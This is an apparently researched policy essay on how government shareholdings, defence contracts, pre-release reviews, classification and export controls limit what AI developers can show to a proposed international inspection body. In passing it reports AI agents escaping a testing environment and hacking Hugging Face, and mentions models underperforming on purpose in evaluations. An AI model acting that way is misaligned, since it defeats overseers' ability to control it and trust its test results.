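# How state ties turn AI developers' trade secrets into state secrets, and what that does to international inspection

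## Trade secrets, state secrets and the data an international body would want

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's most capable AI systems and hold nearly all the evidence about what those systems can do. They keep much of that evidence secret from competitors, but may show it to an auditor, a customer or a regulator when they see a benefit. Governments have begun to fund these companies, buy from them and restrict what they may export, and some of those ties bring rules that stop a company from showing certain information to outsiders without official permission. Such rules could limit proposed international inspections of advanced AI, because inspectors can see only what somebody has the right to show them.

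In September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Frontier models are the most capable of their time. The call asks members of the United Nations to consider a new institution that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026).

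Suppose the members of such a body have agreed to meet whenever a model can find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. News leaks that a company in one member state has trained such a model. The body must decide whether to issue a capability finding, a formal conclusion that the system has reached the agreed level. The model, test scores and training logs are all on the company's servers. The company might let inspectors see some of this, but its government regards the company as a national asset and the model as something close to a weapon. The inspectors need permission, and who can give it depends on what kind of secret the data is.

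### Who decides, and who can agree to disclosure

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because others do not generally know it, and that its holder takes steps to protect. The holder may choose to disclose it. A state secret, usually called classified information in the United States, is information whose disclosure a government forbids on grounds of national security or interest, whoever holds it. A method for training a model can be both, and then the company's consent is not enough to permit disclosure.

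| | Trade secret | State secret |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that it is secret | The holder, by keeping it confidential; a court may later disagree | An official with legal authority |
| Who may consent to disclosure | The holder | The government |
| Penalty for a leak | Mostly damages and court orders; in some countries also prosecution for theft | Prosecution, often with the risk of prison |
| Whether a court or panel can review the claim | Yes, though the judge may have to see the secret first | Sometimes on paper; judges tend to defer to the government |
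| How the secrecy ends | Publication, independent discovery or the holder's choice | An official lifts it or a legal term runs out |

Details differ between American and Chinese law, but the row on consent matters most for inspection. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI agreed to give four outside evaluators "deep access", which could include source code, training and evaluation data, and model checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Few things the company owns are worth more to a rival. OpenAI acted under political pressure and linked the agreements to an accord it had signed with the White House, but it had the right to share these secrets. If the government had classified part of that source code, OpenAI could not have made the same offer on its own authority.

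Review is weaker than it looks, even for trade secrets. Under American law, information that is already known or readily ascertainable does not qualify as a trade secret, and the Economic Espionage Act added criminal penalties for misappropriation. But *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that nobody can tell whether an algorithm qualifies without examining its source code, and that disclosing the code could destroy the protection. Most companies therefore just assert secrecy, sometimes over material that may not deserve it. So when a company tells inspectors that something is a trade secret, quite possibly no court has tested the claim. Inspectors have even less to go on with a state secret, because a foreign panel would have to test the claim by asking the government for the information it is withholding.

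A trade secret stops being one once it is published, but a classified American document stays classified even after it leaks. A company could therefore be unable to confirm to inspectors what many people in the industry have already read.

Controlled information falls between trade secrets and state secrets. Its holder needs government permission to pass it to foreigners or the public, even though it is not classified. Technical data under export control is the usual example. This category may matter more to an international body than full classification, because most of its inspectors would be foreigners in any country they visited, and a company can use controlled information in its ordinary business without having the right to show it to them.

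Researchers who design inspection methods often treat commercial and state secrecy as one problem. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) use the term "confidentiality-preserving" for protecting both corporate intellectual property and state secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect that methods good enough to reassure militaries and intelligence agencies could also protect commercial information in most cases. This seems right technically, since a locked enclosure that keeps out a spy will also keep out a competitor. But secure methods don't guarantee that the inspected party will consent. A company can weigh the risk of a leak against sales or reputation and accept it, while an official responsible for a classified programme has much less to gain by agreeing.

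### Four kinds of developer data

Baker and colleagues give several reasons why the body could not just test the product a company sells instead of inspecting its files. Public tests miss systems that a developer runs only in private, for instance for cyberattacks. A dishonest developer might recognise the testers from their prompts or internet addresses and fake the results, although they think recognising testers may be difficult. A public test also would not reveal a model's history. If a model turns out to be easy to misuse, inspectors may want to know whether someone trained its safeguards away or they never worked.

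The body would therefore want developer data, meaning the information an AI company holds about its own models. The data most relevant to a capability finding are model weights, training records, internal capability evaluations and incident reports.

Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model. Inspectors can work without reading the weights if they can run tests and have some assurance that the model they are testing is the one the company trained, not a weaker substitute. A competitor that stole the weights would have a finished product without paying for the training, and a hostile state would have the model's capabilities with no company able to refuse its requests or close its account. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) lists abilities that governments see as grounds for restriction, including designing advanced weapons,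 finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Some developers publish their weights, which leaves no secret to protect. For the rest, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) judges corporate security unlikely to withstand well-resourced state attackers. That gives a government a reason to step in whether or not the company asks, and a reason to dislike any arrangement that gives inspectors a second copy.

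How the member states write the threshold determines what the body needs from training records, which cover computing power, data and methods. If they limit the number of operations in training, inspectors need a reliable total, which they can calculate from the model's design and the amount of training data. If they restrict what the training data contains, inspectors need more detail. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes a hypothetical agreement under which code may make up no more than 5% of the training data and the finished model must score below some level on tests of AI research ability. To check the 5% limit, someone has to identify the training data and separate the code from the rest.

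Methods are the difficult part of these records. The same work points out that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to secure, and an inspector who has seen one can't forget it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly treats the theft of chips as probably much easier to prevent than the theft of weights and algorithmic secrets. A competitor or hostile state that obtained a method would save time and failed experiments, and the state could use the gain in military systems as well as products. How much time they would save is uncertain. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that if leading groups neither published nor leaked, outsiders would have to rely on what the open-source community knows, which might be several months behind the frontier. Stolen methods may also lag the best current practice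 by the time anyone uses them.

Internal capability evaluations, the tests a developer runs on its own models, come closest to answering the body's question directly. Inspectors would want the scores and test questions, and also a record of how hard the testers tried, because a low score can come from a weak model, a careless test or a model that underperforms on purpose.

How much data inspectors need depends heavily on whether they are confirming a capability or ruling it out. Harack and colleagues note that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, whereas proving the absence of one may take a great deal of evidence of various kinds. In the software case, one convincing demonstration could support a finding that the model has crossed the line. To be confident that it has not, inspectors might ask for every version of the model and the results of every relevant test. Ruling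 out a capability would therefore probably expose more secrets than confirming one, which is a problem for a regime whose members mostly want reassurance.

A competitor reading these evaluations would learn where the product is weak. A hostile state would learn what kinds of targets the model can break into. It would also learn what the model can't do, which the owner's government may mind more. Harack and colleagues mention that a state might be bluffing about its power and that an inspection could expose the bluff.

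Incident reports record what went wrong in testing or in use. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, OpenAI said in July 2026 that its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. Such a report can be better evidence of a capability than a test, because the system acted against a real target. The body would need the logs and a description of what access the system had and how much humans helped.

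Competitors would learn fairly little of technical value from such a report. Commercially, the company is more likely to worry about customers and lawyers. ITPro reported that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. A hostile state would look for the flaws the agents used and gaps in the company's monitoring. Once engineers have fixed those, publishing the report is much less dangerous. This probably makes incident reports the easiest developer data to share.

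### National champions

A national champion is a private or state-owned firm that its government supports or shields because it treats the firm's success as a national interest. The older use of the term comes from industrial policy, in which a government picks a company to compete abroad and backs it with subsidies, public contracts and protection from foreign buyers. France did this in computing in the 1960s, when its Plan Calcul produced CII, a manufacturer owned by private industrial groups. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* mentions Canada's $1.6 billion investment in the AI company Cohere, which looks like a recent case of the same approach.

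Sitaraman and Pascal use the term differently in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, which argues that the US government should build its own AI. They write that the firms' status as champions "is about their dominance and market power". On this view, firms can become champions without the government choosing them. A handful of firms grow so large that the government's plans come to depend on them, and their defenders then argue that any restraint would cause the United States to lose to China. This dependence also gives the firms leverage, because a sole supplier can raise its prices or withhold a service over a policy disagreement. Sitaraman and Pascal cite Elon Musk's control of the Starlink satellite network during the war in Ukraine.

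Neither sense requires the state to own shares. A government without them can still place orders, restrict exports and classify information, and it has a motive to do so once it believes that it will lose if the firm loses. But the interests of a private firm and its government can still differ. Sitaraman and Pascal note that technology companies seek profit for their shareholders, which does not necessarily overlap with national security, and give this as the reason the United States has strict export and arms controls. In a state-owned laboratory, one owner could in principle decide about both kinds of secret. A private champion might be glad to show a favourable evaluation to reassure customers abroad, while its government would rather no foreigner saw it. Or the government might want an inspection deal while the company fears exposing its methods.

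### No international body can demand the data today

No international body has the power to demand this data today. The September 2026 call is not binding, and neither the United States nor China signed it. It creates no UN agency, sets no technical thresholds and mandates no global testing, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The closest equivalent is the European Commission, which can require documents from companies that offer general-purpose models in the European Union. But it regulates only one market, and the EU's AI Act excludes systems that serve only military or national security purposes.

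Proposals for international inspection go further than current practice. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines an International AI Agency that would inspect only the largest data centres and design its visits to avoid undermining trade secrets. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) look at how governments could turn broad goals into concrete claims that another country can check. They caution that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

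For now, oversight depends on national governments and the companies' consent. The American companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). In a separate, voluntary declaration led by France, several governments and AI companies promised early warnings of serious incidents and a public repository of risk assessments. Global News reported that the repository would hold only non-sensitive information. It could still include a good deal about the companies' evaluations and incidents if the companies decide what is sensitive, but if their governments decide, it may contain very little about the models that worry other states most.

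## How governments become investors, customers and gatekeepers of AI developers

A government can gain a say over what an AI company shows foreigners without owning the company, by holding some of its shares, using its models in the armed forces, or testing new models before their public release. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, counts all of these as steps towards nationalisation. Kalash argues that most democracies are unlikely to seize an AI company outright, but that nationalisation has already begun, because it usually starts with equity stakes, public contracts and national-security vetoes. These ties differ in what they let a government inspect, since an official who tests a model has access to the model, while a shareholder may see only the accounts.

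### Shares

In August 2025 the US government invested $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel for a stake of about 10%, according to Avcioglu's *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (2026). President Trump had been calling for Intel's chief executive to resign, but stopped when the government took its stake. He has since boasted that the holding is worth more than $60 billion, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*.

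Intel's announcement of the deal described the government's ownership as passive, with no board seat, governance rights or information rights. The shares therefore gave officials no right to examine Intel's manufacturing methods. But the government made a paper gain of around $50 billion on them, which gave it a reason to dislike anything that helps Intel's foreign competitors.

The administration has made similar deals elsewhere. It took a 15% stake in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company. In May 2026, the Commerce Department agreed to give about $2 billion in grants to IBM, GlobalFoundries and seven other companies working on quantum computing in exchange for shares. The government's stake in GlobalFoundries is reportedly 1% (Deutscher 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*).

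The US government has discussed taking stakes in AI developers but, judging by the July 2026 reports, has not made a deal. Trump confirmed on 5 June 2026 that officials were considering such stakes, which would make the public "a partner". The evidence for a figure of 5% is weaker. The Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported on 2 July that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that each leading American developer give 5% of its equity to a public fund. Business Standard's *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake, say reports* adds that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. The fund would be modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. OpenAI's contribution would have been worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation. Engadget described the talks as very early and said that a deal would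 need approval from Congress.

Anthropic seems to have stayed out of these talks, though the evidence is thin. Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake* cites a single unnamed source who said the administration and Anthropic had not discussed a stake. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake* describes a different idea that Anthropic has suggested, a "digital dividend" that would pay Americans out of taxes on AI companies. This would give the public a share of the profits without making the government a shareholder.

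A 5% holding in a separate fund would probably give the government little access to model weights or training records, though the terms could change that. Kalash recommends that governments keep any shares passive, with limits on voting, but also suggests that a state which supplies money or computing power should bargain for access rights and for a third party to hold copies of safety documents in escrow.

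Ownership more clearly affects the government's motives. If an international body published a finding about a model's capabilities that frightened customers or led to a pause in sales, the US government would lose money as an owner. Kalash worries that a state with a stake may investigate the company less aggressively at home. It could equally become less willing to let others investigate. Foreigners would notice the conflict of interest. Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Reuters to expect buyers in Europe and Asia-Pacific to reconsider whether American model providers are neutral, and other governments to demand similar arrangements as a condition of entering their markets. A rival state would have even more reason to discount an American official's assurance about a company that the American public partly owned.

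### Defence and intelligence contracts

As a customer, the state can come to depend on a developer's service. In July 2025 Anthropic won Pentagon work worth $200 million, and several US agencies had been among its early partners, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. Google, OpenAI and xAI won Pentagon awards of up to the same amount that summer. Anthropic had also built Claude Gov, a version of its Claude models for agencies that work with classified information.

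These contracts produce a new kind of evidence about how a model behaves on military and intelligence tasks, even when they don't give the government the company's weights or training methods. If a model fails or behaves strangely on a classified network, the company may be unable to tell an international body, because describing the incident would reveal what the agency was doing. Incident reports, which are probably the easiest data for a developer to share when a model is in ordinary use, could then be state secrets as soon as someone writes them.

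The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how an ordinary product decision can become a military matter. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to allow two, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In a September 2026 ruling, Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that Anthropic could enforce its contractual restrictions by training them into the model, so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" running on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

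AI companies often publish what their models will refuse to do, since this reassures customers. But once a model is part of a weapon, an enemy could use a list of its refusals to learn when the weapon won't work. The government then has a good reason to keep the list from foreign inspectors, even if the company would willingly share it.

### Review before release

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of the most capable AI models before their release. A company that takes part gives the government its model up to 30 days before public release. The order expressly disclaims any power to require licences or permits for AI models, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) explains.

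The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified way of testing models' cyber capabilities. They would use it to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) adds that the NSA, an intelligence agency, administers the tests.

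This is very close to what an international body would do to issue a capability finding about cyberattacks, except that the American tests are secret. An American company could therefore have official evidence of whether its model had crossed the threshold and be unable to share it. The government has not published the terms that determine whether a company may share its own result. An international body could run its own tests, but if its conclusion differed, it could not easily explain why without knowing the American questions or threshold.

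The White House also had no plans to publish the framework for the review, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini 2026). On 4 August, three days after the deadline, companies met officials to go over a draft, and it was unclear whether the text was final. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that a government can't regulate such important technology with secret, voluntary rules. Smaller developers were also unhappy, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan 2026). Forlini leaves open whether officials kept the framework secret for security reasons or simply to avoid outside comment.

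The review may also be less than fully voluntary. In June OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, and the government worked closely with the company before the model came out on 9 July. Anthropic had by then suspended its most capable models under an export-control order. Later in July, Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. After the events of June, companies are unlikely to think they can ignore a government request without consequences.

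The review gives the state more direct access than any other American tie, because officials handle the model itself. It also gives them a reason for secrecy unrelated to the company's profits. If the NSA finds that a model can break into a certain kind of system, that finding is useful to an attacker and may be useful to the NSA. In practice, the review also gives the government some say over when a model comes out, even if the order disclaims that power.

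### The White House accord

Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary and has four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The companies promise to stop their models from breaking into technical systems in unintended ways.

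According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord establishes no common, government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Judging by these terms, the state gets rather little. It gains no shares and no formal say over release, and the outside auditors report their findings first to the company's board committee.

This may help an international body, because an auditor's report is developer data that the company itself holds and can show to outsiders unless some other rule forbids it. But each company hires its own auditor, so a rival government may give the report little weight. Such reports may become more common. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) suggests that voluntary commitments of this kind can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

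By early December 2026, according to CNA, the companies had committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and would try to have the board committees meet by then to review compliance. They also agreed to announce, by the end of 2026, a process for monitoring whether their models access systems in unexpected ways.

The government's side of the arrangement has meanwhile moved closer to the intelligence agencies. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads the force, which is meant to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (*Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, 2026). If audit reports start to pass through Clayton's office, an official with the power to classify them will read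 them.

### Chinese state money and the "national team"

The Chinese state also invests in AI companies and picks favourites among them. Outsiders can document its money far better than its instructions.

A national fund for China's AI industry was registered in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), some of it from the state's semiconductor fund. City governments invest as well. In March 2025 the developer Zhipu announced money from state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. Cities compete to attract such companies, so their motives include jobs and tax revenue as well as national strategy. These investments mean that several public bodies lose money if a foreign competitor copies Zhipu's methods.

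The size of a Chinese state holding is a poor guide to the influence and access it gives the state. In 2021 a state-backed investor took a 1% stake in the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and is a large AI developer, and gained the right to name one of the subsidiary's three directors. A director can ask for information that an outside shareholder never sees, so this stake probably gives the Chinese state more access than the US government has through its 10% stake in Intel.

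The government has also openly named its preferred companies. In 2017 the science ministry chose a "national team" for AI and assigned each member a field to lead. Baidu got self-driving cars, Alibaba city management, Tencent medical imaging and iFlytek speech. The ministry later added other companies. Members were supposed to build platforms that other Chinese companies could use, so the scheme encouraged them to share technology within China. It is weaker evidence about today's leading developers, because Zhipu did not exist in 2017 and neither did DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose cheap and capable models drew worldwide attention in January 2025.

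DeepSeek grew on money from the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, so the state had no obvious financial hold over it. In March 2025, The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, were screening potential investors before they could meet the company's managers, and that some employees faced limits on foreign travel. State television showed Liang at President Xi Jinping's meeting with business leaders in February 2025.

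If the report about screening is right, the screening matters more for secrecy than a state shareholding would. Serious investors ask to see a company's technology, costs and plans before they invest. An official who decides which investors get a meeting therefore also decides who may learn these things, without having to classify any documents. An international inspector would presumably need the same official's approval.

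### When a government calls a developer a security risk

Governments also tie companies to themselves, or to their rivals, by declaring the companies dangerous. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after their contract talks failed. The label, traditionally associated with foreign adversaries, bars defence contractors from using Anthropic's products in Pentagon work.

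The government relied on two statutes, and the courts have split. In August a federal court in California ruled that the first designation was invalid under its statute and was also unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority read the statute behind it, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, as requiring no malicious intent. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and was not thinking of an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

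The second designation therefore remains in force (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Such requests usually fail, but Morse thinks the court will probably grant this one, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

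This treatment doesn't seem to have pushed Anthropic away from the state or left it freer to deal with foreigners. Four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic signed the White House accord. In June, with the designation already in place, the government had restricted foreigners' access to its models. So officials considered Anthropic too unreliable to supply the Pentagon because of its terms, but still thought its models' capabilities made them too valuable for foreigners to use.

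The ruling may also affect companies that are not in a dispute with the government. National Law Review notes that officials could now use the statute against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants. A supplier with large defence contracts would have to think carefully before showing an international body something that officials had merely asked it to keep private.

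American listings of Chinese companies work differently, because a rival government makes them. Organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List need a licence to receive American technology, which the department usually refuses. The department added several Chinese AI companies in 2019, including SenseTime and iFlytek, over their alleged part in surveillance in Xinjiang. In January 2025 it added Zhipu, which it accused of helping to modernise China's military. The same month, the Pentagon added Tencent to its separate list of Chinese military companies. Being on that list damages a company's reputation and restricts its business with the Pentagon, but does not block exports to it. Zhipu and Tencent disputed the claims against them.

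A company on the Entity List loses its normal access to American chips and software, and some foreign investors and customers will avoid it. It must then look for replacements at home, where the government is involved in chip supply, data centres and investment funds. It also has less to lose abroad by refusing to cooperate with inspectors. Inspection itself becomes riskier, because inspectors looking for something else might find evidence of work for the Chinese military, which could help the US government defend or extend the listing.

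Zhipu partly fits this pattern. Money from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu arrived within about two months of its addition to the US Entity List, but it already had state investors, so the restriction can't explain the whole relationship. The company also wasn't isolated internationally. It sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, which meant publishing a prospectus that foreigners could read. Being put on the Entity List probably strengthens existing state ties, and has less effect on a company that can still raise money elsewhere.

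### Are a company's secrets a national asset?

Many of these measures reflect the belief that a country is worse off when one of its AI companies loses a secret. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected advanced AI to decide military power within years. He argued that the methods for building it would then be worth more than most of what governments already classify, and that companies protecting them like ordinary software start-ups were in effect giving them to China. He expected the US government to eventually take charge of development.

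Congress considered a narrower form of the question in May 2025, when a House subcommittee held a hearing on trade secrets and what its title called the "global AI arms race". Helen Toner of Georgetown University and John Villasenor of the University of California, Los Angeles, testified. The hearing's premise was that theft from an AI company harms the country as well as the company, which is much easier to accept than Aschenbrenner's forecast. That premise has since entered official policy. The order of June 2026 commits the United States to protecting American intellectual property and technological advantages from foreign adversaries, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

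This is a strong argument for better security against spies, but a weaker one against inspection, because inspectors, unlike spies, work under limits the host has agreed to. An official who believes the secret could decide a war may still refuse inspection, judging even a small chance of a leak too great. Refusing makes most sense if the secret would otherwise last. If competitors are likely to discover the same method within months anyway, the country risks only a short lead by allowing inspection, and might get to inspect its rival's models in return.

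Critics of the argument disagree about who would end up with too much power. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long opposed government control of AI development because he expects it to slow innovation and concentrate power in the state. Sitaraman and Pascal worry more about the companies' power. If a firm can escape regulation by calling itself a national asset, the public bears the risk while shareholders keep the profit.

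The two criticisms would affect international inspectors differently. Under Thierer's approach, most developer data would remain trade secrets, which companies could agree to show. They might well refuse, but inspectors would at least be negotiating with the data's owner. The government-built AI that Sitaraman and Pascal want would presumably create new state secrets. But a government with its own models might depend less on private ones, and might care less if a private company showed inspectors its data.

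Kalash makes a more modest proposal to keep the government's roles apart. A separate fund would hold any shares, and no ministry that buys or regulates AI would control it. Kalash has domestic regulation in mind, but the same separation could help with foreign inspectors. An official deciding on a request for access could then consider the danger to national security without also considering the share price.

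## How United States law turns company information into controlled information

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, governs most classified information in the United States. It lets an official classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. An official therefore can't classify a company's file just because it would help an enemy. The information must also fall within one of eight subject areas, and the official must have formal authority to classify it and be able to describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

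The subject areas that can be classified include scientific and technological matters relating to national security, which would easily cover a test showing that a model can break into power stations. Most developer data can't be classified, however, because it doesn't meet the ownership condition. When a company trains a model with its own money and staff, it owns the weights, logs and test scores. Government shares in the company don't change this, since owning a tenth of Intel doesn't make the government the owner of Intel's files. Federal rules for contractors who do classified work follow the same principle. If a contractor develops something outside a classified contract, the government can classify it only if it incorporates classified information the contractor already had, or if the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it.

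Company information most often meets the condition through a classified contract. The agency tells the company which subjects are classified and at what level, and employees then mark their own documents to match, often before any official has read them. If a company trains a model further on classified documents, the new weights would presumably be classified too, because someone with the weights might be able to extract parts of the documents.

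A joint evaluation produces both government and company information. When the NSA tests a company's model before release, its questions and results are government information, which it can classify. The company's weights and its own tests don't become classified because officials tested the model. The order defines control as the authority of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it. The NSA did not originate the model, so keeping a copy on a government server does not put the model "under the control of" the government in this sense. As far as is publicly known, no court has had to apply this definition to an AI system.

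When officials classify something, they normally set a date for declassifying it, usually ten years ahead and at most 25. Members of the public can request an earlier review, and employees with clearance can challenge the classification. These routes are far too slow for AI, where a model may be obsolete within a year or two. A more useful option for inspectors is that an agency can authorise the release of classified information to a foreign government or an international organisation without declassifying it, although the agency, rather than the company, then chooses what the inspectors see.

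### Nuclear information and the SILEX case

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 applies to information regardless of who owns it. It creates a separate category called restricted data, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special materials that fuel them, and the use of those materials to produce energy. People often call this information "born secret" because it is restricted as soon as it exists, whoever thought of it. It stays restricted until the Department of Energy removes it from the category, and the restriction does not expire automatically.

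The government has very rarely used this power on a private company's own invention. The known case is SILEX, a process the Australian company Silex Systems developed to enrich uranium with lasers. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or, if enriched further, a bomb, and a compact laser plant might be easier to hide than older kinds. In June 2001 the Department of Energy determined that certain information about the process was restricted data. Its rules at the time required the secretary or deputy secretary to make such a decision personally and in writing, which suggests that the government considered it an exceptional step.

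Silex Systems kept its invention and went on trying to make money from it, but it could no longer choose freely who saw the technology. The United States and Australia had already signed an agreement in 1999 that let them cooperate on the process, and people working on the secret parts needed security clearances. Silex Systems now part-owns an American company, Global Laser Enrichment, that is developing the process commercially. So classification doesn't have to end a business, and it can allow sharing across a border, but in this case the sharing was with a close ally under an agreement between governments.

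Congress has not passed a "born secret" law for AI, and it would have to before officials could treat a privately developed training method as the Department of Energy treated SILEX. Some people in Washington might like such a law, but it would be hard to write because the methods behind language models overlap with those that thousands of companies and universities use, whereas enriching uranium is a narrow activity that few people have the equipment for.

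Under existing law, a correct answer on how to build a nuclear weapon could be restricted data even if a private company's AI model produced it on a private server. Companies have difficulty testing their models for such answers because most of their staff aren't allowed to know the correct ones. Anthropic has therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the nuclear arsenal, whose experts tested its Claude models. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that they had jointly built a filter for dangerous nuclear conversations. The government experts supplied a list of warning signs, detailed only to the level the company's engineers were allowed to see. An international body would have the same difficulty with its own staff and might have to settle for a similar list.

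### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government impose secrecy on inventions described in patent applications. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publishing the invention would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must order the inventor to keep it secret and withhold the patent. The order lasts a year, but the agency can have it renewed repeatedly. An inventor who violates the order can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years.

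Inventors under a secrecy order can ask for permission to show the invention to particular people, appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, or claim compensation. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s. Many cover government-funded work, but some cover inventions made without it. In 1978 the patent office imposed orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and on a voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and his partners had developed privately. The government lifted both orders within months, after public protests.

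No secrecy order on a frontier AI model is publicly known. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the government doesn't publish the inventions it has made secret. Such orders are probably rare, though, because the Invention Secrecy Act applies when someone files a patent application. AI companies tend to keep their most valuable training methods as trade secrets, and model weights aren't something companies patent. A company can avoid a secrecy order by not filing, so the Act gives companies one more reason not to publish their inventions.

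### Export controls reach information the government doesn't own

Export controls also apply regardless of who owns the information, and they cover far more subjects than nuclear law. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which apply to goods, software and "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use something. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the purpose. Most commercial information doesn't need a licence. The State Department runs a separate, stricter system for military items, which could cover a model that a company designs for a weapon.

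A company can export information without sending it abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a company in San Francisco shows controlled source code to a French engineer in its office, that counts as an export to France, unless the engineer is a lawful permanent resident of the United States.

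The controls no longer block an export if the company gets a licence, BIS drops the item from its list, or the information becomes public, since the regulations generally don't cover what is already widely available. This makes them fairly flexible compared with classification.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the unpublished weights of certain advanced AI models to the list. The control applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that hardly any model had reached at the time. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* calls the restrictions the first of their kind. They had almost no practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and that month the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told his officials not to enforce the rule, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI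 Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The control stayed in the regulations until BIS removed it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

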